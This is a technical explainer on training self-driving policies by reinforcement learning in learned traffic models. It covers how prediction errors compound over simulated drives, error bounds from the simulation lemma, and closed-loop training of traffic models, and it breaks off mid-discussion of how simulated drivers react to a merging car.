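# Training Driving Policies in Learned Traffic Models: Compounding Prediction Error and Model Exploitation

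## What does it mean to train a driving policy in a learned traffic model?

A driving policy is the function in a self-driving car that turns what the car observes into its next action, such as steering or braking. One way to obtain a policy is reinforcement learning, in which a computer improves it by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Training in a learned traffic model means running these trials in a simulation where a neural network, fitted to recorded driving, predicts how the other road users move. Simulated trials are cheap and put nobody in danger. However, prediction errors accumulate over a simulated drive, and a policy trained for a high score can come to rely on them.

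The idea of training a policy in a learned model predates its use in driving. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, credit Ha and Schmidhuber with the basic method of fitting a generative model of an environment and then training a small controller on its output. Researchers call a learned model of a whole scene a world model, and in driving it often predicts camera images or a compressed form of them. A learned traffic model in the narrower sense predicts only where the other road users go.

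### A merge at ten decisions a second

A driving policy that makes ten decisions a second makes 80 during an eight-second merge from a slip road onto a busy motorway. The *state* at each decision is everything relevant to what happens next: the position, heading and speed of the car the policy controls (the *ego car*) and of the vehicles around it, a second or so of their past movement, and the layout of the lanes. The *action* is what the ego car does for the next tenth of a second, such as an acceleration and a rate of turn. The *reward* is a number the designer assigns to each step, for example positive for progress along the road and strongly negative for a collision. The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state.

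The *discount* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much the future counts. A reward that arrives $k$ steps from now enters the sum multiplied by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision five seconds ahead keeps about 61 per cent of its weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it keeps about half of one per cent, and the policy has almost no incentive to start braking for it. A common shorthand is the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of future steps that count: 100 steps (ten seconds) for 0.99, and ten steps (one second) for 0.9. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards,

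$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

The expectation runs over the policy's own randomness and over whatever the traffic may do. The traffic enters through the *transition model* $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the ego car's action. On a real motorway the world supplies this rule. In a simulation somebody has to write it down or fit it to data, and it helps to split it in two:

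$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = P(e_{t+1} \mid e_t, a_t)\; P(o_{t+1} \mid s_t, e_{t+1}),$$

where $e$ is the ego car's own motion and $o$ the motion of everybody else.

The ego car's motion can be calculated from mechanics. A car travelling at 25 metres per second that brakes at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second covers 2.49 metres and slows to 24.8 metres per second. Simple formulas have limits, however. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) found that their early simulated cars took sharp curves at speeds no real car could hold, so they capped the available tyre friction. They also varied the strength of steering and acceleration by up to 10 per cent from car to car and hid this variation from the policy. Policies trained without it made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a simulator with more complex vehicle dynamics. These details are troublesome,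 but engineers can measure a car's brakes and tyres.

The motion of everybody else on the road depends on human decisions. The driver coming up in the motorway lane may brake to let the ego car in, hold her speed, or close the gap. If she brakes at 2 m/s² for three seconds, she ends up nine metres, or about two car lengths, further back than if she had held her speed. Whether the merge is safe depends on her choice, which the laws of mechanics can't determine. The learned traffic model estimates it from recordings of what drivers did in similar situations, which is the only way to estimate it.

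Training then runs as a loop, starting with a scene from a recorded drive that consists of the map and one second of real movement on the slip road and the motorway. After that second, the recorded traffic is no longer used. The policy assigns probabilities to the possible actions, and the computer draws one, such as a mild acceleration. The computer then uses the laws of mechanics to calculate the ego car's new position. The traffic model takes the updated scene as input and predicts the next movement of every other vehicle. A short program computes the reward by checking whether any two vehicles overlap and how far the ego car has come. The predicted scene becomes the input for the policy's next decision, and the cycle repeats for a set number of steps. This simulated drive is called a rollout, and the number of steps is the rollout length.

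After a batch of rollouts an algorithm adjusts the policy. One of the simplest is REINFORCE, which moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} R_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^i \mid s_t^i),$$

where $R_i$ is the total reward of rollout $i$ out of $M$. Actions from rollouts that ended in a clean merge become more probable, and actions from rollouts that ended in a crash less so. The next batch starts from the adjusted policy.

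### CorrectionPlanner, a worked case

*CorrectionPlanner* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, March 2026), from Johns Hopkins University and the carmaker XPENG, follows this formulation closely. The state contains the map, the route, and the past movement of the ego car and other road users. The action is a motion token, one of 1,024 predefined changes in position and heading that each last half a second. The policy therefore decides twice a second, whereas the merging car above decides ten times. The transition model is a neural network that predicts the other road users' next tokens given the ego car's. The researchers trained it on recorded driving and then froze it.

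The reward has two terms:

$$r = \text{progress} \times \mathbf{1}[\text{no collision}] - \mathbf{1}[\text{collision}].$$

The progress reward is the policy's progress as a fraction of the human driver's in the recording, capped at 1. A merge that covers 90 per cent of the human's progress receives 0.9, and a rollout with a collision receives −1. Guo and colleagues kept the progress term because a policy can avoid most collisions by hardly moving. They left out all other terms, including comfort, arguing that more signals complicate training.

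The policy first learns to imitate recorded human drivers. It then trains with reinforcement learning on about 100,000 scenes, chosen because rollouts in them may end in collisions. This second stage uses REINFORCE with a penalty for drifting away from the imitation policy. The new part of the method is a check before each action. A second network, the collision critic, estimates whether the proposed movement will lead to a collision within the next 2.5 seconds. If it predicts a collision, the policy takes the rejected movements as input and proposes another, up to five times in the setting that worked best. The critic also learns from rollouts in the traffic model, so its estimates of danger depend on the same predicted traffic as the policy.

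Guo and colleagues tested the result in two simulators built on recorded driving, Waymax and nuPlan. The other cars there either repeat their recorded movements or follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a hand-written rule that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car ahead and how fast that gap is closing. The test traffic thus differed from the training traffic, which makes the test more informative than a score inside the model would be. It is still not a road. In Waymax with IDM traffic the planner had a collision rate of 1.68 per cent, against 2.36 per cent for the best competing method. With recorded traffic the figures were 2.43 and 3.02. An ablation, in which they removed parts of the method one at a time, shows where the gain comes from:

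| Version | Collision rate, Waymo scenes (%) | Collision rate, nuPlan scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.34 | 2.63 |
| Imitation with correction | 2.31 | 2.58 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning, no correction | 2.21 | 2.39 |
| Full method | 1.68 | 2.04 |

Reinforcement learning in the traffic model does little by itself. On the Waymo scenes it removes 0.13 percentage points, or fewer than sixty scenes if the test covered all 44,096 in the validation set. Correction without reinforcement learning does even less. Combining the two produces most of the improvement, so rollouts in the learned traffic seem to have helped mainly by teaching the planner when to reconsider a movement and what to do instead. The improvement came with a drop in progress on the Waymo scenes, from 95.77 to 94.23 per cent of the human driver's.

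### How the traffic models are fitted

A traffic model has to produce more than one possible future. Suppose that half of all drivers in the motorway lane brake for a merging car and the other half close the gap. A network trained to output a single best guess will tend to predict the average of the two, which is a driver who does neither. Rahmani and colleagues identify this as a weakness of models that regress directly to the next position. The main families of model differ largely in how they represent the possible futures.

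Token models predict traffic somewhat as a language model predicts text. *SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the model on which CorrectionPlanner's traffic is built, cuts recorded trajectories into half-second pieces and clusters them into a vocabulary of tokens. The network takes as input the map, cut into pieces of at most five metres, and the past tokens of every road user. For each road user, it outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Fitting the model means minimising the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the movement that came next in the recording. If the model gives "brakes gently" a probability of 0.3 and the recorded driver braked gently, the loss for that step is −ln 0.3, about 1.2; with a probability of 0.9, it would be about 0.1. Because the model outputs a list of probabilities, it can rate both yielding and closing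 the gap as likely and the average of the two as unlikely. However, the tokens represent movement only coarsely, and one badly sampled token can put a car in an implausible place from which the next prediction has to start.

A latent-variable model represents randomness with a hidden variable that summarizes the scene. *TrafficSim*, by Suo, Regalado and colleagues, takes a detailed map, the traffic signals and the past positions of all road users as its input, $X$. It draws a random vector $Z$ from a distribution that depends on $X$, and a deterministic network then turns $X$ and $Z$ into plans for all road users at once, several time steps long. One draw of $Z$ can represent a van yielding and the car behind it slowing down, and another can represent the van not yielding, so the plans from each draw are consistent with each other. During training, a second network is given the recorded future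 and proposes the $Z$ that best explains it. The loss combines the distance between the decoded plans and the recorded movements with the mismatch between that $Z$ and the distribution based on $X$ alone. Suo and colleagues added a penalty for collisions between simulated cars because recordings contain too few dangerous moments to teach avoidance by imitation alone.

A diffusion model generates traffic by starting with random noise and removing a little at a time until a plausible set of trajectories remains. To fit the model, the computer adds noise to recorded joint trajectories, and the network learns to predict that noise, given the map and the current scene. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for simulation. The model outputs a joint plan of accelerations and turning rates for the reactive road users,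 and a kinematic formula converts the plan into positions. The vehicles carry out the first part of the plan, and the model then plans again from the new scene. Diffusion produces varied traffic, but Rahmani and colleagues point out that it is slow, because every new plan needs several passes through the network.

World models predict the whole scene, not just the road users. They take a history of observations, often from several cameras, together with the ego car's action or planned path. They then predict either the next set of images or a latent state, a compressed vector $z_{t+1}$ drawn from $p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$ on which the policy can act directly. Image models suit policies that drive from cameras, since those policies cannot use a list of positions as input. *X-World 1.6* (2026) still partly separates the ego car from its surroundings, because an ordinary simulator advances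 the ego car's state before the world model generates the resulting camera views. But the behaviour of other drivers is only one part of what the model generates, and *ReactDrive* (2026) points out that a visually convincing video may still get their responses to the ego car wrong. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports safer driving after reinforcement learning in such a model, measured on 1,000 simulated scenes and not on the road.

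Fitting any of these models to recordings does not test how it responds when an outside policy drives the ego car, as happens in policy training. That policy may behave in ways the model would not have produced. Developers often evaluate a traffic model by letting it drive every car, which doesn't test this condition either. *AutoWorld* (2026), a traffic simulator trained partly without labels, was tested with outside planners driving the ego car. The simulator's score for physically feasible motion fell from 94.89 to 89.38 with a rule-based planner and to 88.05 with a learned one. The drop looks tolerable because the simulator still did much better than the rival model in the comparison, but it comes from replacing only one driver.

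### Replay, rules and self-play

The oldest substitute for a traffic model is log replay, in which the other road users repeat their recorded movements and ignore the ego car. Every movement is real, which no model can match, and the replay stays realistic as long as the ego car does roughly what the recorded car did. If it merges a second later than the recorded car did, the car behind may drive into it, because that driver was reacting to the earlier merge. Replay can also make driving too easy, since a gap that a driver opened for the recorded car stays open however aggressively the ego car approaches it. *DriveMLP* (2026) nonetheless uses log replay deliberately. Its reward compares the ego car step by step with the human driver's path, which would lose its value as a reference if the surrounding cars reacted.

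Hand-written rules such as IDM do react to other vehicles, keeping simulated cars in lane and at a distance, and they reproduce aggregate traffic flow. However, a car-following rule responds only to the vehicle ahead in its own lane, so by itself it cannot make room for a car still on the slip road. Suo and colleagues list yielding, merging and nudging past a stopped vehicle among the behaviours these rules miss. In their comparison, cars under IDM seldom collided, but even in the best of 15 simulated runs they finished an average of 4.97 metres from the recorded vehicles' final positions, compared with 1.13 metres for TrafficSim.

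In self-play, copies of the policy drive all the cars. The approach needs no recordings of human driving, and *TerraZero* (2026) explains that the difficulty adjusts itself because the surrounding traffic improves along with the policy. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy this way on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. They report that it outperformed earlier methods on recorded real-world scenes without training on any human data. This is strong evidence that a policy can learn much of driving without a model of human drivers.

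Self-play gets human driving conventions wrong. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters at junctions and roundabouts between a car on the main road and a car behind a stop line on a side road. No two cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of the encounters. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed who yielded in only one encounter. The reward had no term for stop lines, so the copies of the policy had learned another way to determine priority, which worked because both cars ran the same policy. A human driver on the main road, however, expects to go first. *SPACeR* (2025) therefore uses a token model of human traffic as a reference during self-play. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) adds a small amount of recorded driving for a similar purpose.

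Some systems combine these options. *DriveZero* (2026) assigns each background car to log replay, a rule or a learned policy, and runs up to 196,608 simulated worlds in parallel. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) combines predicted, reactive cars with others that follow the log. It reports up to 27.0 per cent fewer collisions on one dataset and 79.5 per cent fewer on a denser one. Its baseline is open-loop training, which only compares outputs with a recording. The figures therefore support closed-loop training, where the ego car's outputs determine what happens next, more than they support any particular source of traffic.

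### Why not learn on the road?

The standard objection to training in real traffic instead of these substitutes, given by Sisask and colleagues, is that reinforcement learning needs far more experience than anyone can safely collect on real roads. Their two policies trained on 57 and 630 years of simulated driving, and at ten decisions a second, 57 years is about 18 billion decisions. A thousand cars driving day and night could cover 57 years in three weeks, so the main obstacle is safety rather than volume. A policy that learns by trial has to try bad actions to find out that they are bad, and on a motorway it may learn that a gap was too small by causing a crash involving people who never agreed to take part. Researchers have done reinforcement learning in a real car, as Rahmani and colleagues note, but for lane following, a much simpler task than merging among other drivers.

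Developers therefore work mostly from recordings, and it matters whether the set of recordings is fixed. Each version of the policy generates new rollouts, but these contain no new observations of human drivers. CorrectionPlanner freezes its traffic model throughout reinforcement learning, and RoXDrive, the public research method that *X-World 1.6* cites as its reference, does the same with its camera-image model. Even if the policy attempts millions of merges, the simulated responses all derive from the same recorded drives.

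Some training loops instead collect new data as they run. The best-known example is DAgger, an imitation learning method that alternates between running the current policy and asking an expert for the right action in the situations the policy reached. The equivalent for a traffic model would be to put the policy in a supervised car, record how real drivers respond to its merges, refit the model and train the policy again. Each round would add data from the situations this policy brings about, where new data is most useful to the model. The process would also be slow and expensive, and the policy would have to be fairly safe before anyone could take it on the road. Rahmani and colleagues list this sort of correction through limited real interaction as future work.

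With a fixed set of recordings, training raises $J(\pi)$ as computed under the fitted transition model $\hat{P}$, but the policy's performance on real roads is $J(\pi)$ under the true transition model $P$. The two values stay close as long as the fitted model predicts real drivers well in the situations that the policy creates, and those situations change with every policy update. It is therefore uncertain how much of a score earned among predicted drivers will carry over to real ones.

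## How does a small prediction error grow over a simulated drive?

A learned traffic model can be accurate one step ahead and badly wrong ten seconds ahead. One-step error is the difference between a prediction made from a recorded scene and what happened a tenth of a second later. Rollout error is the difference after many steps, when each prediction after the first starts from the previous one. Researchers call the growth of error along a rollout compounding error. Reinforcement learning takes place entirely in rollouts, so a low one-step error helps little if the rollout error is large.

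Drift in the predicted state also differs from error in the predicted return, the sum of rewards that training tries to raise. Distance from a recording is easy to measure, but errors in the return mislead training. A car far behind the merge may end up six metres from where a real driver would have taken it without changing the ego car's reward. An error of only half a metre at the ego car's rear bumper can turn a clean merge into a collision, which under CorrectionPlanner's reward would replace a score near 1 with −1.

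### From speed to gap

Suppose the model overestimates the acceleration of the car coming up in the motorway lane by 0.2 m/s² at every step. After a tenth of a second, the predicted car is one millimetre too far forward, an error that a one-step test would barely detect. But it is also 0.02 m/s too fast, and the next prediction starts from that speed. The position error therefore grows with the square of time, from 10 centimetres after one second to 6.4 metres, or nearly one and a half car lengths, after eight. By then the predicted car is 1.6 m/s too fast.

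This growth depends on the errors all having the same sign. If they were equally large but randomly positive or negative, they would partly cancel, and the typical gap error after eight seconds would be about 0.8 metres. An average of one-step errors that ignores their sign can therefore be the same for a harmless model and for one that steadily closes the gap.

So far the one-step error has stayed constant, but in practice it tends to grow. By the end of the merge, the predicted car may be four metres behind the ego car at motorway speed. Few recorded drivers follow that closely, so the network has had few examples to learn from, although it still outputs a probability for every movement. It may predict that the car holds its speed, as most recorded cars do, when a real driver would have braked long before. This is distribution shift caused by the model's own predictions, and it makes the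 next prediction worse.

The error also spreads between vehicles. The car behind the misplaced car responds to the wrong position, and the policy may accelerate to escape a threat that would not exist on a real road. *MRIC* (He and Li, 2024), which presents a method for training simulated traffic, lists this spread among the field's main difficulties because one vehicle's error can eventually affect all the others.

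### The chance that a rollout is still faithful

To calculate how fast this happens, we need a measure of one-step error for a model that outputs probabilities. Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences between the true and the predicted probabilities:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s'} \big|P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\big|.$$

Suppose in some situation 50 per cent of real drivers brake, 30 per cent hold their speed and 20 per cent close the gap, while the model predicts 51, 30 and 19 per cent. The differences are 1, 0 and 1 percentage points, so the two distributions overlap on 99 per cent and δ = 0.01.

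Now imagine a real drive and a simulated one that start from the same scene with the same policy. Because the distributions overlap, we can pair the random draws so that both drives move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − δ. If they are still identical after that step, the same holds for the next one. The chance that they are identical after $t$ steps is therefore at least

$$(1-\delta)^t.$$

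For δ = 0.01 and the 80 steps of the merge, this is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45 per cent. So a model that is 99 per cent right at each step may simulate the eight-second merge faithfully less than half the time.

Lobel and Parr's *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) reaches the same expression by tracking the overlap between the real and simulated distributions of states. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap remains after each step. Older proofs add up the errors instead, which gives a possible divergence of $t\delta$: 80 per cent after 80 steps and an impossible 120 per cent after 120. The sum overstates the divergence because it also counts errors in rollouts that have already diverged.

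The 45 per cent figure requires the limit δ to hold in every state the drive can reach, including states missing from the recordings, and a test on recorded scenes cannot establish that. Total variation distance also ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If the model is certain of one position and the real car ends up one centimetre away, δ is 1, just as it would be if the car were in another lane. The 45 per cent figure also depends on the length of a step. At CorrectionPlanner's two decisions a second, eight seconds take only 16 steps, and 0.99¹⁶ is about 85 per cent. But a driver can do more in half a second than in a tenth, so keeping δ at 0.01 is likely to be harder.

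### From drift to the predicted return

The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in work on exploration in reinforcement learning, limits how much the value of a policy can differ between two transition models. Value here means the expected discounted return, $J(\pi)$. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the expected rewards at step $t$ can differ by no more than the probability that the two drives have diverged, which is at most $1-(1-\delta)^t$. Lobel and Parr discount these differences and add them up. When the reward function itself is exact, the result is

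$$|J(\pi)-\hat{J}(\pi)| \le \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[1-(1-\delta)^t\big] = \frac{\delta H(H-1)}{1+\delta(H-1)},$$

where $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon. The original lemma has only the numerator, $\delta H(H-1)$. For δ = 0.01 the two versions give:

| Effective horizon, in steps | Highest possible return | Original bound on the error | Tight bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
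| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

At a horizon of 1,000 steps, the original bound is almost ten times the highest possible return, so it provides no information. Lobel and Parr prove that no one can tighten their version without further assumptions. Under their bound, the possible error reaches half of the highest return when the horizon $H$ is roughly 1/δ, which for δ = 0.01 means about 100 steps, or ten seconds of driving. With a horizon of ten steps, the possible error falls to about 8 per cent of the highest return, but the policy is then optimized for only about the next second of driving.

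The same reasoning applies to an undiscounted rollout that stops after a fixed number of steps. For the 80-step merge, the error is at most 24.8 out of a possible 80. If the reward runs from −1 to 1, as in CorrectionPlanner, every bound doubles because the reward's range is twice as wide.

These bounds compare one policy in two environments, whereas training picks the policy that does best in the model. The chosen policy may score higher in the model than it would on the road, and the policy that is best on the road may score lower in the model than it should. Lobel and Parr show that the loss from choosing the wrong policy is at most twice the bound. That is 1.7 out of 10 at the short horizon. At the longer one it is 99.5 out of 100, which guarantees practically nothing. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the tight bound to derive a horizon within which a model can't seriously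 misrank policies.

### Why traffic rarely reaches the worst case

Lobel and Parr show that their bound is tight with a simple example. The real environment has two states, one that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and one that gives nothing forever. In the model, each step in the good state has a probability δ of moving permanently to the bad one. Every such error removes all future reward, so errors cannot cancel out. A traffic model would behave like this if it predicted a fatal crash in 1 per cent of all steps on an empty road.

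Ordinary traffic corrects many errors. A driver who gets too close eases off, and a driver who has dropped back catches up, so two slightly different drives tend to become more alike. We can describe this with a factor $K$. If two drives differ by a small distance at one step, they differ by $K$ times that distance at the next, before the model adds a new error ε. After $t$ steps the total is at most

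$$\varepsilon\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{t-1}).$$

Lobel and Parr cite a similar sum derived by Asadi, Misra and Littman. Suppose the model adds two centimetres of error per step. With $K = 0.9$, as in steady car-following, the total error never exceeds 20 centimetres, however long the rollout. With $K = 1$ it reaches 1.6 metres after 80 steps, and with $K = 1.05$ it reaches 19 metres.

$K$ varies along any stretch of road. It can briefly rise well above 1 during a merge, because a half-metre difference in the gap may decide whether the ego car goes in front of the approaching car or behind it. The two versions of the drive then differ by several car lengths and in which car has to brake. In a near-collision, a difference of a few centimetres determines whether the cars crash. The traffic usually settles afterwards, but by then the reward already reflects the outcome.

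The self-correction of ordinary traffic therefore helps least in the scenes where accuracy matters most for training, such as the collision-prone scenes on which CorrectionPlanner trains. An average error measured over all traffic is likely to understate the error at a merge, although the worst-case bound overstates it on a quiet motorway.

### Training the traffic model on its own rollouts

One remedy is to train the traffic model differently. Open-loop training, also called behaviour cloning, starts every prediction from a recorded scene, as SMART's next-token training does. The model never predicts from scenes that contain its own errors, so it doesn't learn to correct them.

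Closed-loop training lets the model drive the traffic in a rollout of several seconds and compares the resulting positions with the recorded ones. If the formula that turns actions into positions is differentiable, training can trace a late error back through every step to the early action that caused it. This helps because a small action error adds far more to the loss at the end of a long rollout than after one step. The acceleration error in the merge produces a squared position error of a millionth of a square metre after one step and 41 square metres after eight seconds.

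The same chain of steps makes training unstable. Tracing an error back through 80 steps means multiplying 80 sensitivities together. If each is 0.9, the product is nearly zero. If each is 1.1, it is about 2,000, and the gradient from one awkward merge can outweigh the rest of the batch. He and Li identify such exploding gradients as a cause of the instability that others had observed. A single recording can't show how to recover from a mistake its driver never made, and they also found that matching the recording gives a car little guidance once it enters a situation that is rare in the data.

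MRIC, the remedy He and Li propose, still compares whole rollouts and adds two training signals. The first is open-loop imitation, which keeps the model close to human driving and stabilizes training. The second is a set of rewards for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic rules, which guides the model where there are no recordings. The method adjusts both signals' weights during training so that they interfere as little as possible with the main objective. He and Li report large improvements over earlier methods on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, including a lower collision rate.

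### What closed-loop training achieves

*Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2023), from the self-driving company Waabi, introduces Reinforcing Traffic Rules (RTR), a method that combines imitation over rollouts with a penalty for accidents. One network controls the acceleration and steering of all the vehicles. It learns to keep them close to their recorded positions, and a reinforcement learning term subtracts 1 from the reward whenever a vehicle collides or leaves the road.

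The researchers trained it on 465 motorway recordings of 20 seconds each and on 167 artificial scenes in which a scripted vehicle does something dangerous, such as cutting in. They tested it on 115 other recordings and 166 other artificial scenes, using the same network design for every training method:

| Training method | Collisions, recorded scenes (%) | Off road, recorded scenes (%) | Distance from recording after 5 s (m) | Sideways part of that distance (m) | Collisions, artificial scenes (%) |
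|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop imitation | 22.13 | 58.68 | 4.50 | 1.84 | 17.00 |
| Closed-loop imitation | 0.89 | 2.48 | 4.98 | 0.66 | 12.13 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.23 | 0.20 | 56.92 | 0.75 | 4.26 |
| RTR | 0.38 | 0.20 | 5.16 | 0.61 | 3.61 |

Open-loop and closed-loop imitation end up about equally far from the recording, yet their collision rates differ by a factor of 25. Another table in the paper gives the distance for closed-loop imitation as 4.50 metres, so it is unclear which of the two is closer. Sideways error, which the total distance doesn't show separately, explains much of the difference in collision rates. Being four metres too far along a lane is often harmless, but drifting 1.84 metres sideways takes a car about half a lane off course.

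Training with penalties alone produces safe but useless traffic, because the cars slow down to avoid accidents and finish 57 metres from where the human drivers were. RTR avoids this by also training the cars to match recordings of normal driving. Its advantage over closed-loop imitation in collision rate is within the margin of error on ordinary scenes but clear on the dangerous artificial ones. In a harder test with types of danger absent from training, RTR's collision rate was 5.0 per cent, against 11.8 per cent for closed-loop imitation.

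Zhang and colleagues also tested whether distance from the recording is a sensible target once a rollout has diverged. If the simulated car merged ahead of a van and the recorded car merged behind it, the loss penalises a reasonable choice. They tried replacing the recording with a frozen imitation model, which can in principle evaluate any situation. Depending on how they applied it, the cars ended up 15 or 26 metres from the recording after five seconds, compared with about 5 for RTR. The frozen model's errors seem to have done more harm than the crudeness of the distance measure.

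A further experiment tested whether better simulated traffic helps train another model. The researchers simulated 589 scenes with each method, trained a prediction network on each set and tested it on real recordings. The network's error was 2.44 metres with traffic from open-loop imitation, 1.75 with closed-loop imitation and 1.58 with RTR. This supports the case for closed-loop training, although a prediction network does not steer the traffic into new situations as a driving policy does.

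In 2025, Bitzer, Cimurs and colleagues at Bosch published a broader comparison, *Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models*. Their data were drone recordings of German motorway entries and exits, the setting of the merge in this report. They cut the recordings into 5,750 ten-second pieces and trained the same basic network with different methods. In the main test the network controlled about 26 vehicles per scene, and the researchers repeated each training run with five random seeds.

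Besides closed-loop imitation they tested adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell simulated scenes from recorded ones and the traffic model learns to make that harder. They also tried adding a collision loss, a penalty for contact between vehicles. The main results were:

| Training method | Vehicles that collide (%) | Frames off the road (%) | Average distance from recording over 5 s (m) | Mismatch in accelerations (× 10⁻²) |
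|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop imitation | 3.10 | 4.36 | 4.15 | 12.54 |
| Closed-loop imitation | 0.51 | 0.68 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Closed-loop and adversarial | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Closed-loop and adversarial, with collision loss | 0.17 | 2.28 | 1.47 | 2.35 |

The last column compares the spread of accelerations in the simulation with that in the recordings, where zero is a perfect match. Closed-loop imitation beats open-loop imitation on every measure in the table. The closed-loop runs started from an open-loop model and trained further, so the extra training may explain some of the gain, but it is unlikely to explain a threefold drop in distance. Among the other methods, only an adversarial version without the comparison of whole rollouts did worse than its open-loop counterpart. Its average distance was 7.8 metres, against 3.42 for the counterpart, and its results varied widely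 between seeds.

The collision loss more than halved collisions but made the driving less realistic. Vehicles spent almost four times as many frames off the road, and their accelerations matched human driving less well. In RTR, the penalty barely changed the distance from the recordings and reduced driving off the road, probably because RTR penalises leaving the road as well as collisions. Bitzer and colleagues penalised only collisions, so a vehicle could avoid contact by driving onto the verge. A low collision rate by itself is therefore weak evidence of realistic traffic.

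They also tested whether training one vehicle at a time, with log replay for the others, is enough. When the closed-loop imitation model trained this way controlled every vehicle, its average distance from the recordings was 1.69 metres, compared with 1.25 metres for a model trained on all vehicles together. A vehicle trained among recorded neighbours never encounters a neighbour's prediction errors during training. The pattern did not hold for every method, and some versions with a collision loss stayed on the road better after training with recorded neighbours.

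### Error growth in camera world models

Both comparisons measure the distance from the recording over a fixed five seconds, so they do not show how the error grows from one second to the next. For world models that generate camera images, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Crisp-Drive*, published such measurements in September 2026. They compared generated and real images after one, three, five and ten seconds. Their measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the statistics of features that an image-recognition network extracts from the two sets of images. Lower is better:

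| World model | 1 s | 3 s | 5 s | 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epona, an earlier model | 15.8 | 35.2 | 47.7 | 83.4 |
| Crisp-Drive without temporal consistency | 17.2 | 37.6 | 67.9 | 81.5 |
| Crisp-Drive with temporal consistency | 12.3 | 24.7 | 46.5 | 69.4 |

All three get about five times worse between one and ten seconds. The measure covers only how the images look, so it can't replace a measurement of position errors.

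The second and third rows differ in what Han and colleagues call temporal consistency regularisation. The world model first predicts the next latent state, the compressed form of the scene, in the usual way. An attention mechanism then forms a weighted combination of the preceding predicted states, five in the default setting. A learned gate $G$, with values between 0 and 1, mixes the two:

$$\tilde{z}_t = G_t \odot \hat{z}_t + (1-G_t)\odot a_t,$$

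where $\hat{z}_t$ is the new prediction, $a_t$ the combination of earlier states and $\odot$ multiplication component by component. If one prediction suddenly departs from the preceding ones, the gate can pull it back. It has less power against a steady bias, because the earlier states contain the same bias. This differs from training a model on its own rollouts, and from the approach of the driver-assistance company comma.ai, which adds noise to past frames in training so that its world model learns to continue from imperfect images.

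The benefit is largest in the middle of the rollout. The regularisation lowers the distance by 21.4 at five seconds but by only 12.1 at ten. Images at ten seconds with regularisation are about as poor as images at five seconds without it, which suggests that the method delays the error more than it stops it. Some of these figures may rest on a copying error, because the same pair of image and video scores appears for Crisp-Drive's basic version at ten seconds in one table and for another model, DreamerV3, at five seconds in another.

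Han and colleagues also report that the regularisation improves driving on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 test routes in the CARLA simulator. The full system completed 63.2 per cent of the routes successfully with the regularisation and 49.2 per cent without it. But the full system also trains its policy in CARLA after training in the world model, which makes it harder to tell where the improvement comes from. In a cleaner comparison, which leaves out that final stage and the system's other additions, the regularisation raises the success rate from 45.3 to 52.5 per cent. The policy in these runs trained on imagined drives of only three seconds, so it gained from more accurate predictions well before the ten-second mark.

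## Do simulated drivers react to the policy's car as real drivers would?

During reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions that the recorded drivers did not take, so the traffic model has to predict how other drivers would respond. Recordings show only which actions and reactions occurred together. Human drivers choose their actions partly by anticipating what the people around them will do, so an action may not have caused the reaction recorded with it. A model can therefore match recorded traffic perfectly and still mispredict how traffic would respond to a policy.

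### Seeing a merge and making one

Imagine 1,000 recorded encounters between a car on the slip road and a driver approaching from behind in the motorway lane. Half of the rear drivers are yielding. They signal this in a way the human on the slip road can see, such as by flashing their headlights, but the recording contains only positions and speeds. The humans on the slip road merge in 90 per cent of the encounters with yielding drivers and 10 per cent of the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that yielding drivers slow down whatever the other car does and that the rest never slow down.

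The recordings then contain 450 merges in front of drivers who yield and 50 in front of drivers who don't. A traffic model fitted to them predicts yielding after 90 per cent of merges, which is correct for the merges that humans chose to make. But a policy that always merges meets all 1,000 drivers, and only 500 of them yield. The model therefore predicts a 10 per cent chance that a driver won't yield, when the true chance for this policy is 50 per cent.

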